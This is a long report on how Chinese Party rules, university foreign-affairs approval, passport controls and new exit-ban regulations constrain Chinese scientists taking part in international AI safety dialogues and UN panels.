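# Political constraints on Chinese scientists speaking in international AI forums

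## Who are the Chinese scientists in international AI forums, and whom do they answer to?

Scientists from mainland China take part in many international discussions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Several signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. Three helped oversee the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how a fairly small group of experts entered these forums from 2023 on and became China's usual voices there.

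Most of these scientists work for public universities or state-backed laboratories. Their employers influence which foreign events they attend and what they say there, though the extent of their influence over what is said is much harder to establish. The US government also restricts contact with these scientists.

### The kinds of forum

Diplomats sort international meetings into tracks. Track I meetings are talks between governments. Track II meetings are unofficial dialogues between experts from different countries, who may have close links to a government but speak as individuals, not as its representatives. Track 1.5 meetings add some officials to the experts.

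Scientists in Track II dialogues usually talk behind closed doors. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. It also suggests keeping some or all of the guest list confidential. It says participants from Chinese institutions will probably have closer government connections, on average, than American participants, and that this may limit what the Chinese participants can say. At the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met, the Soviet participants were likewise closer to their government than the US participants were to theirs.

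Signing a joint statement or open letter differs from talking because the signature is public and permanent, and the signer may have had little say in the wording. The two often happen at the same event. For example, each closed meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in October 2023, ends with a joint statement.

Someone has to put a scientist forward for a government summit or a United Nations panel. On the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this can blur the line between an individual and a national representative. The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. Candidates answer an open call and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the Secretary-General,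 who draws up the list, must also give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", so a member who serves as an individual may still owe the seat partly to a government. The list may include no more than two people of one nationality, and China has two. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, which takes the most dangerous subject off the agenda.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has an even more ambiguous status. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer and colleagues found that it had no separate staff or budget, that its telephone number was at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and that its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its experts also attend Track II dialogues as private individuals, so a foreign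 colleague may not know in which role they are speaking.

Technical conferences are the most routine forum and by far the largest. Scientists attend to present papers or review other people's, and peer review decides whose papers are accepted. No government picks the speakers, but authors may need their employer's permission to travel, and organisers must obey the law of the country they operate from.

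### Who employs them

A few names recur. The posts below are as of June 2025, from Singer and colleagues, unless the line gives another date.

- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), heads Tsinghua's College of AI and is one of the main conveners of IDAIS.
- Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is dean of its Schwarzman Scholars programme.
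- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and so not a scientist at all, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.
- Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.
- Wang Jian, who founded the cloud-computing business of the technology company Alibaba, has directed the research institute Zhejiang Lab since July 2023 and holds one of China's two seats in the UN's *Panel Members* list.
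- Song Haitao, who holds the other, was president of the Shanghai Institute of AI in February 2026, according to Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

At a public university in China, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) committee ranks above the president. This arrangement is set out in the CCP Central Committee's *中国共产党普通高等学校基层组织工作条例* (2021), a regulation on Party organisations in state-run universities. Under Article 3, the president runs the university under the committee's leadership, and the committee decides all major questions collectively. Article 11 gives the Party organisation in each school or department the task of political gatekeeping over hiring, courses, textbooks and "academic activities" (学术活动). Article 12 gives the staff Party branch the same task for professional titles, promotions and appraisals.

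Neither of those articles mentions conferences abroad. However, "academic activities" could include a workshop with foreign partners, and a professor whose remarks abroad caused trouble might be at a disadvantage when considered for promotion a year later. Both points are inferences from the text, not documented cases. Before an event, a professor usually deals with the university's international office, which handles foreign-affairs approval (*waishi shenpi*), the review that an institution or a government office must complete before an employee takes part in an activity with foreign partners.

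Several leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, have signed IDAIS statements. BAAI receives funding from both the central government and the city of Beijing. Guest and colleagues call it a quasi-government organisation and could think of no real US equivalent.

The state also wants scholars at academies and policy think tanks to speak abroad and raise China's discourse power (*huayuquan*), the Party's term for the ability to set the words and agenda of international debate. Zhang (2022), in *Chinese governance of International Acadamic Exchanges*, a study for a research centre at Leiden University, interprets a 2015 government document as making think tanks agents of public diplomacy. Zhang concludes more broadly that Beijing wants academic exchange on its own terms and is not trying to reduce it. A scholar who stays away from AI forums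 out of caution is therefore also failing to do something the state has asked for.

The 2021 regulation does not cover private firms, and for a long time the travel controls did not cover their staff either. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reports that officials have held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies for years, and that they extended the controls to private companies in 2026.

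Many of these scientists have more than one employer. The IDAIS participant list identifies Tang Jie as a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu, and Huang Tiejun as chairman of BAAI and a professor at Peking University. Someone in this position can satisfy one institution and still be in trouble with the other.

### Party membership, rank and secrets

Three things can give scientists duties beyond those of their job. The first is Party membership, which places them under Party discipline, including a 1981 code of conduct for dealing with foreigners. Article 6 of the code forbids members to build personal relations with foreigners. Zhang points out that most of the academic exchange of the past forty years could not have happened if anyone had applied this rule literally. But it remains formally in force, and officials can invoke it when they want to.

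Scientists who hold senior university posts are more closely tied to the Party than ordinary professors are. Under the CCP Central Committee regulation, a university's Party committee selects, appraises and supervises the managers within its authority, and must put political criteria first when it chooses them. University leaders who are Party members normally join the committee or its standing committee, whose members must carry out its collective decisions. A dean or president who signs a document abroad is therefore harder to present as a private individual than an ordinary professor would be, even if the document says that people signed in a personal capacity.

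Scientists who work on classified projects face further, more concrete restrictions. Zhang gives the example of two technical universities, in Xi'an and Dalian, whose secrecy rules in principle bar scholars from taking papers or hardware with classified content abroad. The rules also bar foreign academics from visiting classified projects.

Computer scientists, professors of international relations and founders of AI companies may all receive invitations to the same workshop on AI risk, but these duties combine differently for each profession. Zhang found that officials worry about natural scientists leaking classified technology, research projects and data, and about social scientists making remarks that depart from the official line or hurt China's image. Founders may hold no Party post and teach no students, but they have commercial knowledge that the state has come to treat as strategic.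 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that selected AI specialists at private firms now need approval from the authorities before any trip abroad.

AI safety fits this scheme badly, and I would expect trouble there. No: the difficulty is plain from the statements themselves.

A computer scientist who calls for internationally agreed red lines on AI development is commenting on foreign policy as well as software, and so faces the risks of a social scientist in addition to those of a technical researcher.

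### Four constraints, and the evidence for each

These scientists face limits on whether they may take part, which subjects they may discuss, and which texts they may sign. They also face pressure from the United States. The evidence is much better for some of these constraints than for others.

On the Chinese side, the best-documented constraint is the need for permission to take part. Ministries and universities publish many of their rules, and some scholars have complained about them in print. Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* (2021) that departments had widened the range of exchanges needing approval and raised the level at which scholars must seek it. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*, Jia added that some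 scholars had missed conferences because approval did not come in time. The evidence on private firms is weaker and comes largely from press reports citing unnamed sources. One published rule, however, applies to everyone. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes travel restrictions of September 2026 that allow exit bans (orders not to leave the country) on grounds of industrial or technological security.

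The published rules on what subjects scientists may discuss deal mainly with secrets. The limits on opinion are vaguer, and the evidence for them comes from scattered incidents. In 2014, for instance, the Party's disciplinary body accused the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences of letting foreign forces infiltrate it ideologically. Zhang, who reports the case, calls such findings anecdotal and declines to estimate how common the concern is. Self-censorship, which means leaving something unsaid for fear of consequences without being told to, is even harder to document because there is no order to leak.

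Public lists of signatories show very little about why Chinese scientists sign a statement or don't. Xue Lan signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice in 2024 but not the one from Oxford in 2023. The lists don't show whether Xue was absent, disagreed with the text or lacked permission. Most claims about scientists' reasons are inferred from lists like these.

Pressure from the United States is the easiest to trace, because much of it is published law and policy. The US Commerce Department has put BAAI on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The US-China Education Trust (USCET 2026) reports that new state laws and tighter research-security rules at US universities (measures meant to keep research from reaching a foreign government or military) have cut academic travel to China. The US government also objects to some of the forums themselves.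 The Inquirer reported that it opposed the UN panel on the ground that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. The published rules don't show how many Chinese scientists stay away because of them.

Direct testimony from the scientists is rare for several reasons. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. Confidentiality rules that protect participants in Track II dialogues also keep their accounts out of print. Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Zhang cites, warned that colleagues, officials and social media users in China may pick up remarks made abroad and attack the speaker.

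Those who do complain tend to use the state's own vocabulary. Jia's article opens with a line from President Xi Jinping on openness and argues that fewer approvals would help scholars to tell China's story. Jia also sits on the Standing Committee of China's national political advisory body, as Pekingnology's *Jia Qingguo calls on Beijing to relax control to encourage non-govt efforts* notes, and so has protection that a junior researcher lacks. Critics can also spread the blame. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, a volume of 27 essays that a Washington think tank and Peking University organised together, criticises the treatment of every part of the relationship as a security matter and describes the harm to both countries.

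The largest gap in the evidence is on AI researchers. All the commentaries by Chinese scholars that Zhang found came from the social sciences or humanities, and Zhang warns that the findings may apply less to natural scientists. The study also dates from 2022, before most of the AI forums existed. Much of what outsiders believe about the position of Chinese computer scientists is therefore based on political scientists' complaints and on rules written for everyone.

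## How does a Chinese academic get permission to take part in a foreign event?

An academic at a public university in China needs the university's permission to attend a conference abroad, and usually to join one by video. For a trip, the university checks the invitation, the funding and the traveller, and in some cases a city office or a ministry must also agree. Most travellers then need an official passport and a visa. Universities commonly ask staff to apply about two months ahead.

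Permission to take part in a foreign event is part of foreign-affairs approval, and no single published law sets out the procedure. Party and government offices issue guidance, ministries and cities adapt it, and each university writes its own version, so deadlines differ between universities. Zhang's 2022 Leiden study is still the broadest account in English. It draws on policy documents, university rules and articles by Chinese scholars, and covers only contact between individual academics. Universities have since issued rules that add considerable detail.

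### From the invitation to the trip report

An academic first needs a letter of invitation. Beijing Normal University's staff guidance of April 2026 requires a signed letter on headed paper from a foreign counterpart of suitable rank, stating the purpose, activities, dates and funding of the visit. The university refuses invitations sent through an agency or issued by foreign organisations based in China. Nankai University's travel rules of March 2024 also require the letter to come from the country that the academic will visit. This could cause trouble for a dialogue held outside its organisers' country.

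Next, the academic's department posts the planned trip on an internal website or a notice board for five working days. At Nankai, the notice includes the travellers' names and posts, the itinerary, the flights, the budget, the invitation and a description of the inviter. At Beijing Normal University, the academic can apply only if nobody objects. Posting the details is a reasonable check on junkets, but it is a problem for closed dialogues, whose organisers may have promised to keep the guest list confidential. Nankai exempts trips that involve secrets or special state assignments, but has no exemption for cases where a foreign host wants discretion.

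The academic then fills in an online form. For a trip of seven days or more, Beijing Normal University also requires the organiser's programme. At Peking University's School of International Studies, which published its procedure in December 2019, the administrative head and the head of the Party committee both sign and seal the form. The university's international office then takes five to ten working days to process it, and the president's office takes another five to ten. With the five-day notice, these steps take three to five weeks.

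The more senior the academic an organiser invites, the more approvals that person needs. At Nankai, an ordinary professor's application ends with the university leader in charge of foreign affairs, but a dean's goes to the head of the university's Party committee. The president and the Party head must approve each other's trips and then send the applications to the Ministry of Education. Age can also be an obstacle. In its checklist for official trips, Tsinghua University asks travellers aged 65 or over for a health certificate, and it does not normally send anyone aged 75 or over.

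At some universities, a government office must also approve the trip. Under rules from March 2025, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology submits every official trip to the city's foreign affairs office for approval. Local staff at Beihang University's institute in Hangzhou need a stamp from the city's education bureau and then approval from the city's foreign affairs office.

Nankai can approve many trips itself, but its rules call for higher approval, depending on the circumstances, when an event touches on "important sensitive questions" or the destination is a sensitive place. If the inviter has a "special or complex background", the case gets a stricter review or goes to a higher authority. The rules don't define any of these terms. A machine-learning conference would probably raise no difficulty, but a closed forum on AI and international security run by a foreign think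 tank easily could.

Before leaving, Nankai staff attend a briefing in their department and sign papers that the department keeps on file. Once abroad, they may not stay longer or add a city without permission, so a professor at a forum in Paris would need approval to accept a late invitation to stop in Brussels on the way home.

The obligations continue after the trip. Peking University asks for a report within 15 days. Tsinghua University's *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请（90天（不含）以下）*, a guide to its application system, allows a month. Nankai posts the report for five working days, leaving out anything secret, and requires the department to interview the traveller within 30 days and keep a record. A university may therefore have a written account of a meeting that participants thought was private. How much detail travellers include is unknown.

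Penalties range from lost reimbursement to Party discipline. Nankai does not reimburse trips it did not approve beforehand, and it can suspend further applications from staff who change their route or keep their passport. Peking University (2015) sent travellers a reminder quoting the Party's disciplinary rules, under which a member who overstays or changes route with harmful results can receive a warning or, in serious cases, lose a Party post.

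### Official trips, private trips and the passport

Chinese rules divide foreign travel into official trips (*yingong*), made for an employer, and private trips (*yinsi*), made for oneself. A trip to a conference counts as official, and needs approval, whoever pays for it. Beijing Normal University's *关于2023年心理学部非事业编教职工因公出访流程的通知* (2023), an instruction for contract staff in its psychology faculty, classes conferences and lectures abroad as official even when the individual or the foreign host covers the cost. Peking University adopted a similar definition in 2012, according to *HRIC Comment on and Translation of Peking University’s Rules on Participation* (2020), an analysis by the non-governmental organisation Human Rights in China.

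An academic also can't easily travel as a tourist and give a talk. Guangzhou University announced in 2024 that it would not, in principle, accept private-trip applications from staff who planned to attend a conference in their university role. Nankai University's 2016 rules limit private travel to tourism, family visits and other personal business. Changzhou University's August 2025 rules do count self-funded study and exchange as private travel, but the university approves each trip separately and expects staff to go during holidays.

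An official trip normally requires an official passport, separate from the one people use for holidays. Beijing Normal University staff can apply for one only after their trip is approved. At Nankai, the international office keeps the passport between trips, and the traveller must return it within seven days of coming home. The Beihang institute allows three working days. Even if the destination requires no visa, a Beijing Normal University professor with an official passport must carry an exit certificate from the Ministry of Education, or border officers will not let them leave.

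Some universities make exceptions and let academics travel on private passports, but the trip remains official and still needs approval. Postdocs and contract staff at Beijing Normal University use their private passports after the university has approved the trip. At Nankai, a professor who wants to do the same must give reasons in writing and get the consent of the department head, the personnel office and a university leader. Peking University's School of International Studies also accepted private passports in its 2019 procedure.

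Even a private passport may be out of reach, since officials hold those of many academics.

### How the rules changed between 2013 and 2026

Chinese academics needed approval for foreign travel before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. When Central South University rewrote its travel rules in August 2015, it cited Party documents from 2008 and 2012 as part of their basis. But many of the detailed restrictions date from the years just after Xi took power.

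The conference rules in Ministry of Education document No. 63 of 2013 required an international conference to serve an important need of the institution or of China's diplomacy. They also required universities to strictly limit conferences held by foreign non-governmental organisations, which could affect AI dialogues that foreign nonprofits organise. Zhang describes the document's terms as vague.

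Peking University's rules on hosting international conferences, revised in September 2022, cover any meeting with participants from three or more countries, and the university also applies them to bilateral meetings. Hosts must find out beforehand who is coming and what they will discuss, and assess the risks. They need advance approval to invite foreign politicians, former politicians or embassy staff, which makes a Track 1.5 dialogue harder to hold on campus than a purely academic one.

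According to Zhang, Ministry document No. 1 of 2015 limited trips abroad to five days for one country, eight for two and ten for three, with no more than six people in a group. Longer stays were possible in a few cases, such as when there was no direct flight. South China University of Technology applied the document in March 2016, and its *华南理工大学因公临时出国（境）管理办法（2016年修订）* (2016) instructed departments to be selective in accepting invitations to conferences abroad.

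These limits soon stopped applying to most academic trips. In 2016 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council circulated new guidance on teaching and research staff. East China Normal University applied it that July by removing all limits on the number of trips, group size and length of stay for academic exchange. Zhang's study leaves out this change, which makes the 2015 limits look more binding on professors than they were by 2022. Chen Wenling, of the think tank China Centre for International Economic Exchanges, was still asking for relief from the five-day rule in December 2020, which suggests it remained a nuisance outside universities.

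The guidance reached professors through several layers of government, each of which could add conditions. Beijing Forestry University, for example, based its December 2016 version on the central guidance, a Ministry of Education notice and rules from the city of Beijing. East China Normal University and Nankai extend the exemption to academics who hold leadership posts, but Beijing Normal University still applies numerical limits to its deans and other senior staff, even on academic trips.

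The limits still apply to administrative trips, such as visits to negotiate a partnership. If a trip combines academic and administrative business, Beijing Normal University applies the stricter rules. It isn't clear how a Track II dialogue on AI would be classified. Researchers attend and discuss research, but drafting a policy statement is unusual for an academic conference. The classification would seldom affect the length of stay for a two-day forum, since five days would be enough. It could matter more for the annual plan and budget, which universities control more tightly for administrative travel.

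East China Normal University's 2016 flowchart still required applications to go to Shanghai's foreign affairs office, and the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology had the same requirement in 2025. The British Council's *China relaxes controls on academic and research staff travelling overseas* was therefore too broad when it concluded, soon after the guidance came out, that universities no longer needed government approval to send staff abroad.

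For leading universities, the larger change came in 2019, when the Ministry of Education transferred some of its approval power to them. Zhang writes that all 75 universities in a national excellence programme received this power, although the ministry headline in Zhang's footnote gives the number as 49. Wuhan University was already using delegated powers in April 2019, before the ministry's announcement that November. The transfer covered travel abroad and visits by foreign scholars but not conferences, the part of the system that Jia Qingguo, the former Peking University dean, most wanted to change.

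Nankai University replaced its 2020 travel rules in 2024, and the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology replaced its 2022 rules in 2025. Both new versions keep the five-, eight- and ten-day limits for administrative trips and restrict academic travel less. The basic distinction made in 2016 between administrative and academic travel has therefore survived, even as the state has tightened control over AI specialists by other means.

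### An invitation with three weeks' notice

Suppose that an AI professor at Beijing Normal University receives an invitation on a Monday to a two-day forum in Germany that opens exactly three weeks later, which leaves 15 working days. The table uses the university's estimates from April 2026 and assumes that the department posts the trip at once and nobody objects. It counts eight weeks as 40 working days.

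| Step | Time needed | Finished at the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Department posts the trip | 5 working days | Day 5 |
| University reviews the application | 7 to 10 working days | Day 12 to 15 |
| Foreign Ministry issues an official passport | 7 working days | Day 19 to 22 |
| Embassy issues a Schengen visa | at least 8 weeks advised | Day 59 to 62 |

The forum opens on day 16. Without a passport, the professor misses it by at least several days, even if every office works as fast as the university expects. The visa makes the trip hopeless, because travellers to the Schengen countries (mostly EU members) must wait for a fingerprint appointment that the Foreign Ministry books for them, and the university advises allowing ten weeks at busy times. For Germany and a few other countries, travellers can pay for a faster appointment, but that would not save two months. The full sequence takes about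 12 weeks, which fits the university's advice to apply three months ahead.

A professor who already has a valid Schengen visa in a valid official passport might just arrive in time, as might a postdoc with a visa in a private passport. The university could finish its review between day 12 and day 15, in time for a weekend flight. But both would still need the university to accommodate a trip that nobody could have included in the plan departments submit at the start of the year.

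Most other universities would probably reject the application as late. Nankai requires 45 days' notice for a foreign trip, the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology eight weeks and South China Normal University 60 days. These deadlines involve no political judgement about the forum. An organiser who hears that the professor "could not get approval in time" cannot tell whether the deadline was the real reason or a polite excuse.

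### Online events, interviews and meetings at home

The professor could ask to join by video instead, which also requires permission, but three weeks would probably be enough. On 20 August 2020, when the pandemic had moved most conferences online, Peking University issued a notice on online international conferences with foreign organisers. Human Rights in China published a translation. Staff and students had to apply at least 15 days ahead, through the same procedure as for a trip abroad. They had to submit an invitation or notice stating the theme, topics and agenda, and follow secrecy rules while taking part. The same procedure applied to conferences with organisers in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

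Human Rights in China asked whether a mainland legal expert would even dare to apply to join a seminar on Hong Kong's national security law. The application itself would create a record of the expert's interest in the subject. The organisation also objected that the notice did not define secrets. The university's 2012 travel rules, on which the notice relies, mention political, military, economic and technological secrets.

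Academics in China were less alarmed. In Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020), scholars said the rules differed little from existing practice. One expected the university to apply them flexibly, and a foreign academic there had heard of them only from the press.

Zhang found wording almost identical to Peking University's at universities in different parts of China, including the University of Science and Technology of China and Guangdong University of Technology. Organising an online conference required three months' notice. Zhang found no published government order behind these rules but thought the authorities had probably coordinated them. The Peking University notice supports this, since it begins by citing unnamed documents from higher authorities on managing online contact with foreigners.

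The rules also remained in place after the first months of the pandemic. In 2021 Beijing Normal University added online conferences to its approval system. Tsinghua University lists its form for online meetings as valid indefinitely. On the form, applicants give the organiser's name and country, the content of the meeting and why they need to attend. The system fills in their political affiliation automatically.

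Zhang reports that scholars now also need approval for interviews with foreign media and for events in China that foreigners organise, but identifies no published rule for either. If the interview requirement is as general as Zhang suggests, permission to attend a forum would not cover talking to a foreign journalist there.

The most detailed complaint about such practices is in Jia's 2021 proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body. He wrote that some institutions required approval before an employee met a foreigner, at least two people from the Chinese side at the meeting, and a detailed written record afterwards. He said they also limited meetings with the same foreigner to two a year. The South China Morning Post translated the two-person requirement as the approval of two persons. The Chinese text, which Zhang reproduces, says that two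 or more people must go together, which is more intrusive because a colleague hears the whole conversation.

Jia accepted that some control was necessary, but he wanted to restrict it to scholars who work with classified information or projects, and to let universities decide for themselves whether to hold a conference. His examples show that such rules existed at some institutions. He gave no names or numbers, so it is unclear how many AI researchers must bring a colleague when they have coffee with a foreigner.

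Chen Wenling proposed a different remedy, a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" for what academics say abroad. It would address the fear of trouble afterwards, which faster approval would not.

### The 2022 Asian studies conference

Universities seem to have enforced the rules on online events loosely for some time. That changed, at least for a few scholars, at the Association for Asian Studies' annual conference in March 2022, held in Honolulu and online. In NPR's *China tightens restrictions and bars scholars from international conferences*, four people with direct knowledge said that Chinese security officers and education officials had stopped at least five scholars in China from attending online sessions, citing the requirement for university permission.

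After one scholar presented a paper, police officers visited the scholar's home and asked questions for hours, partly because they considered the paper's title "incorrect". NPR saw the paper and found that it did not deal with subjects the authorities normally treat as sensitive, such as Tibet, Xinjiang or human rights. University administrators told participants in another panel to cancel. The participants told their foreign colleagues that they were withdrawing for "medical reasons" and hoped to return "in less sensitive times".

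The association confirmed that some scholars in China had been pressured to withdraw, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese academics ‘pressured’ into conference withdrawal* (2022). Others took part without trouble. Michel Hockx of the University of Notre Dame heard one speaker in China give a talk, but at another panel he attended, the Chinese participant was absent without explanation. James Millward, a historian at Georgetown University, concluded that officials had begun enforcing existing approval rules more strictly, rather than imposing a sudden general ban.

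Millward's explanation fits the documents well. NPR dates the approval requirement for foreign trips to 2016, but Peking University had one in 2012, and the online version was a year and a half old by the time of the conference, so officials didn't need a new rule. The system is hard to predict in large part because officials can cite a requirement that nobody has enforced for months when they want a legal reason to act.

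It is less clear why they acted then, but the association itself may have been part of the reason. A year earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had sanctioned Joanne Smith Finley, a member of one of the association's governing councils. She studies Chinese policy in Xinjiang and had just organised two panels on the region. The known cases all come from Asian studies, and none involves a computer scientist.

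### Did the rules aim to stop academic exchange?

After the conference, Millward told NPR that the doors had "slammed shut". Steve Tsang, director of the China Institute at SOAS in London, was more cautious. He described a policy, dating from 2013, of seeking foreign technology while keeping out liberal ideas, and said the government had steadily tightened control over scholars outside science and engineering. Zhang, who looks mainly at the travel limits, argues that many of them were a by-product of the anti-corruption campaign.

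On the travel limits, the evidence supports Zhang. In December 2012 the Party's Politburo adopted Xi's "eight-point regulation", a set of rules on frugality and discipline that called for fewer conferences and smaller delegations abroad. The stated purpose of Document No. 1 of 2015 is to implement this regulation. The document forbids travellers to bring their spouses, a rule that makes more sense as a way to prevent holidays at public expense than as a way to control ideas. Central South University cited the same regulation in the opening line of its 2015 travel rules.

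The campaign still affects travel. In March 2025, Tongji University issued a reminder about the eight-point regulation. Its school of economics and management responded with *关于实行经管学院“教职工行政经费公派出国（境）”学院OA系统预报工作的通知* (2025), which added a round of review for trips that staff pay for from administrative funds.

In 2016 the government lifted the limits on researchers' travel, and in 2019 it let leading universities approve that travel. These changes also suggest that it does not want to keep researchers at home. The 2025 rules of the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology encourage researchers to take part in high-level exchange abroad, and provide for strict control only of non-academic visits.

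The controls on online events, interviews with foreign newspapers and meetings on campus are about secrets and what people say to foreigners, as is Nankai's special treatment of sensitive subjects. Corruption cannot explain these controls, because such events involve no hotels, banquets or accompanying spouses, and Nankai's treatment of sensitive subjects has nothing to do with money either. For researchers, these controls have lasted longer than the numerical limits on travel, which in most cases lasted barely a year.

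The way universities assign blame makes both kinds of control stricter in practice. The Shanghai university's principle is that whoever sends a traveller, and whoever approves the trip, is responsible for it. An official may therefore have to answer for approving a visit that ends badly, but risks little by delaying a harmless one. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' newspaper expressed doubt that the transfer of approval power would make travel easier, partly because some university administrators regarded the paperwork as necessary protection against risk.

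## How have China's travel controls on AI specialists tightened since 2025?

In early 2025, Chinese officials were advising leading AI specialists at private companies to avoid the United States. By May 2026, some of these specialists needed permission for any trip abroad, and by late September, some of their spouses and children did too. All of this comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources. A published regulation, State Council Order No. 841, also took effect in September. It lets the government ban people from leaving China if they break technology-export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

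Officials can require people to get permission to travel even if they have done nothing wrong, but can impose an exit ban under the regulation only after a violation. Press coverage often conflates the permission requirement with the regulation.

### From advice to permission

According to a Taipei Times summary of a Wall Street Journal report from 28 February 2025, Chinese officials discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went anyway had to report their plans first and, once home, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities worried that travellers would give away confidential information about China's progress in AI, and that a foreign government might detain them.

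The mention of allies matters for AI forums because the IDAIS meetings in Oxford and Venice and the February 2025 Paris summit all took place in allied countries. The debriefing, like the trip reports that universities require, could also reveal what happened at a closed dialogue.

The Journal also reported that the founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, and that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to the Paris summit. If the Journal's sources were right, the cancelled visit was clearly official interference. Liang's refusal may not have been, because the Taipei Times gives no reason for it.

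Fifteen months later, the advice had become a requirement for some people. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, published on 26 May 2026, reported that government agencies had begun telling selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for approval. The new requirement covers all foreign travel, including trips to workshops.

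Bloomberg's sources said the agencies choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. A conference organiser therefore can't tell from a job title whether an engineer needs permission. It is also unclear how many people are on the list, which agency grants approval and how long approval takes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

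On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the requirement now extended to some relatives. 黃's (2026) account of the report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. The measure is not a blanket ban, and it may not apply to every listed specialist's family. The evidence is fairly thin. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account with longer passages from the original, cites two sources as saying that agencies had told several specialists about the family requirement. It adds that the government plans to lengthen the list over time.

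Another Newtalk article, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), mentions speculation that the authorities want to stop whole families from fleeing the country. If so, the extension of controls to family members was not aimed at conferences. It could still make conference speakers more cautious, since trouble abroad might now make it harder for their families to travel.

### The text of Order No. 841

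The State Council's order on exit and entry is dated 22 July 2026, according to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026). The government published it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Several of its 19 articles deal with everyday matters, such as the agents who handle travel paperwork and safety warnings for tourists. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, described the safety warnings at some length and did not mention technology.

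Article 4, the most important part of the regulation for scientists, allows exit bans on three grounds. The table is based on the Chinese text and English translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
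| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or other body has verified the case | Six months to three years from the person's return |
| A breach of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

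The law firm DLA Piper's guide for multinational companies, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, also notes that technology cases have no fixed time limit. The maximum for acts abroad is three years, the length of a full term on the UN's scientific panel on AI.

English translations of the second ground differ. Sinocism has "national security and interests", but Mok and DLA Piper both write "or". Under the "or" reading, officials could ban someone whose unlawful act abroad had harmed only China's interests, a much broader concept than security. The Chinese conjunction (和) normally means "and", but officials may not read it so strictly.

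Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to challenge it. The article sets no deadline for this notice. The authority may also withhold notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Officials could plausibly use this exception in many technology cases, and a scientist might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

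Article 3 requires travellers to give true reasons for their trips and lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data to check them. If a professor tries to avoid university approval by calling a conference a holiday, officers can refuse to issue travel documents or stop the professor at the border. Whoever writes a letter of invitation is responsible for its accuracy. An organiser who describes a policy dialogue as a technical workshop to ease its approval could get the guest into trouble.

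By 2023, 14 Chinese laws already authorised exit bans, according to *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*, an analysis by Nye and Sun (2026) for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. They also found that mentions of exit bans in published court verdicts roughly doubled each year from 2021 to 2024, although that count covers all kinds of civil and criminal cases. In April 2026 the State Council issued two more regulations that allow exit bans, one on supply chains and one on resisting foreign jurisdiction. Order No. 841 then explicitly linked exit bans to breaches of technology-export rules.

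### The approval list and the exit ban

The order does not seem to be the legal basis for the approval list. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) conclude that the order creates no new system of exit approval, and write that the authorities are not allowed to bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. A founder listed as important to the country may not have broken any rule, and a spouse travelling on holiday fits the cases in Article 4 even less.

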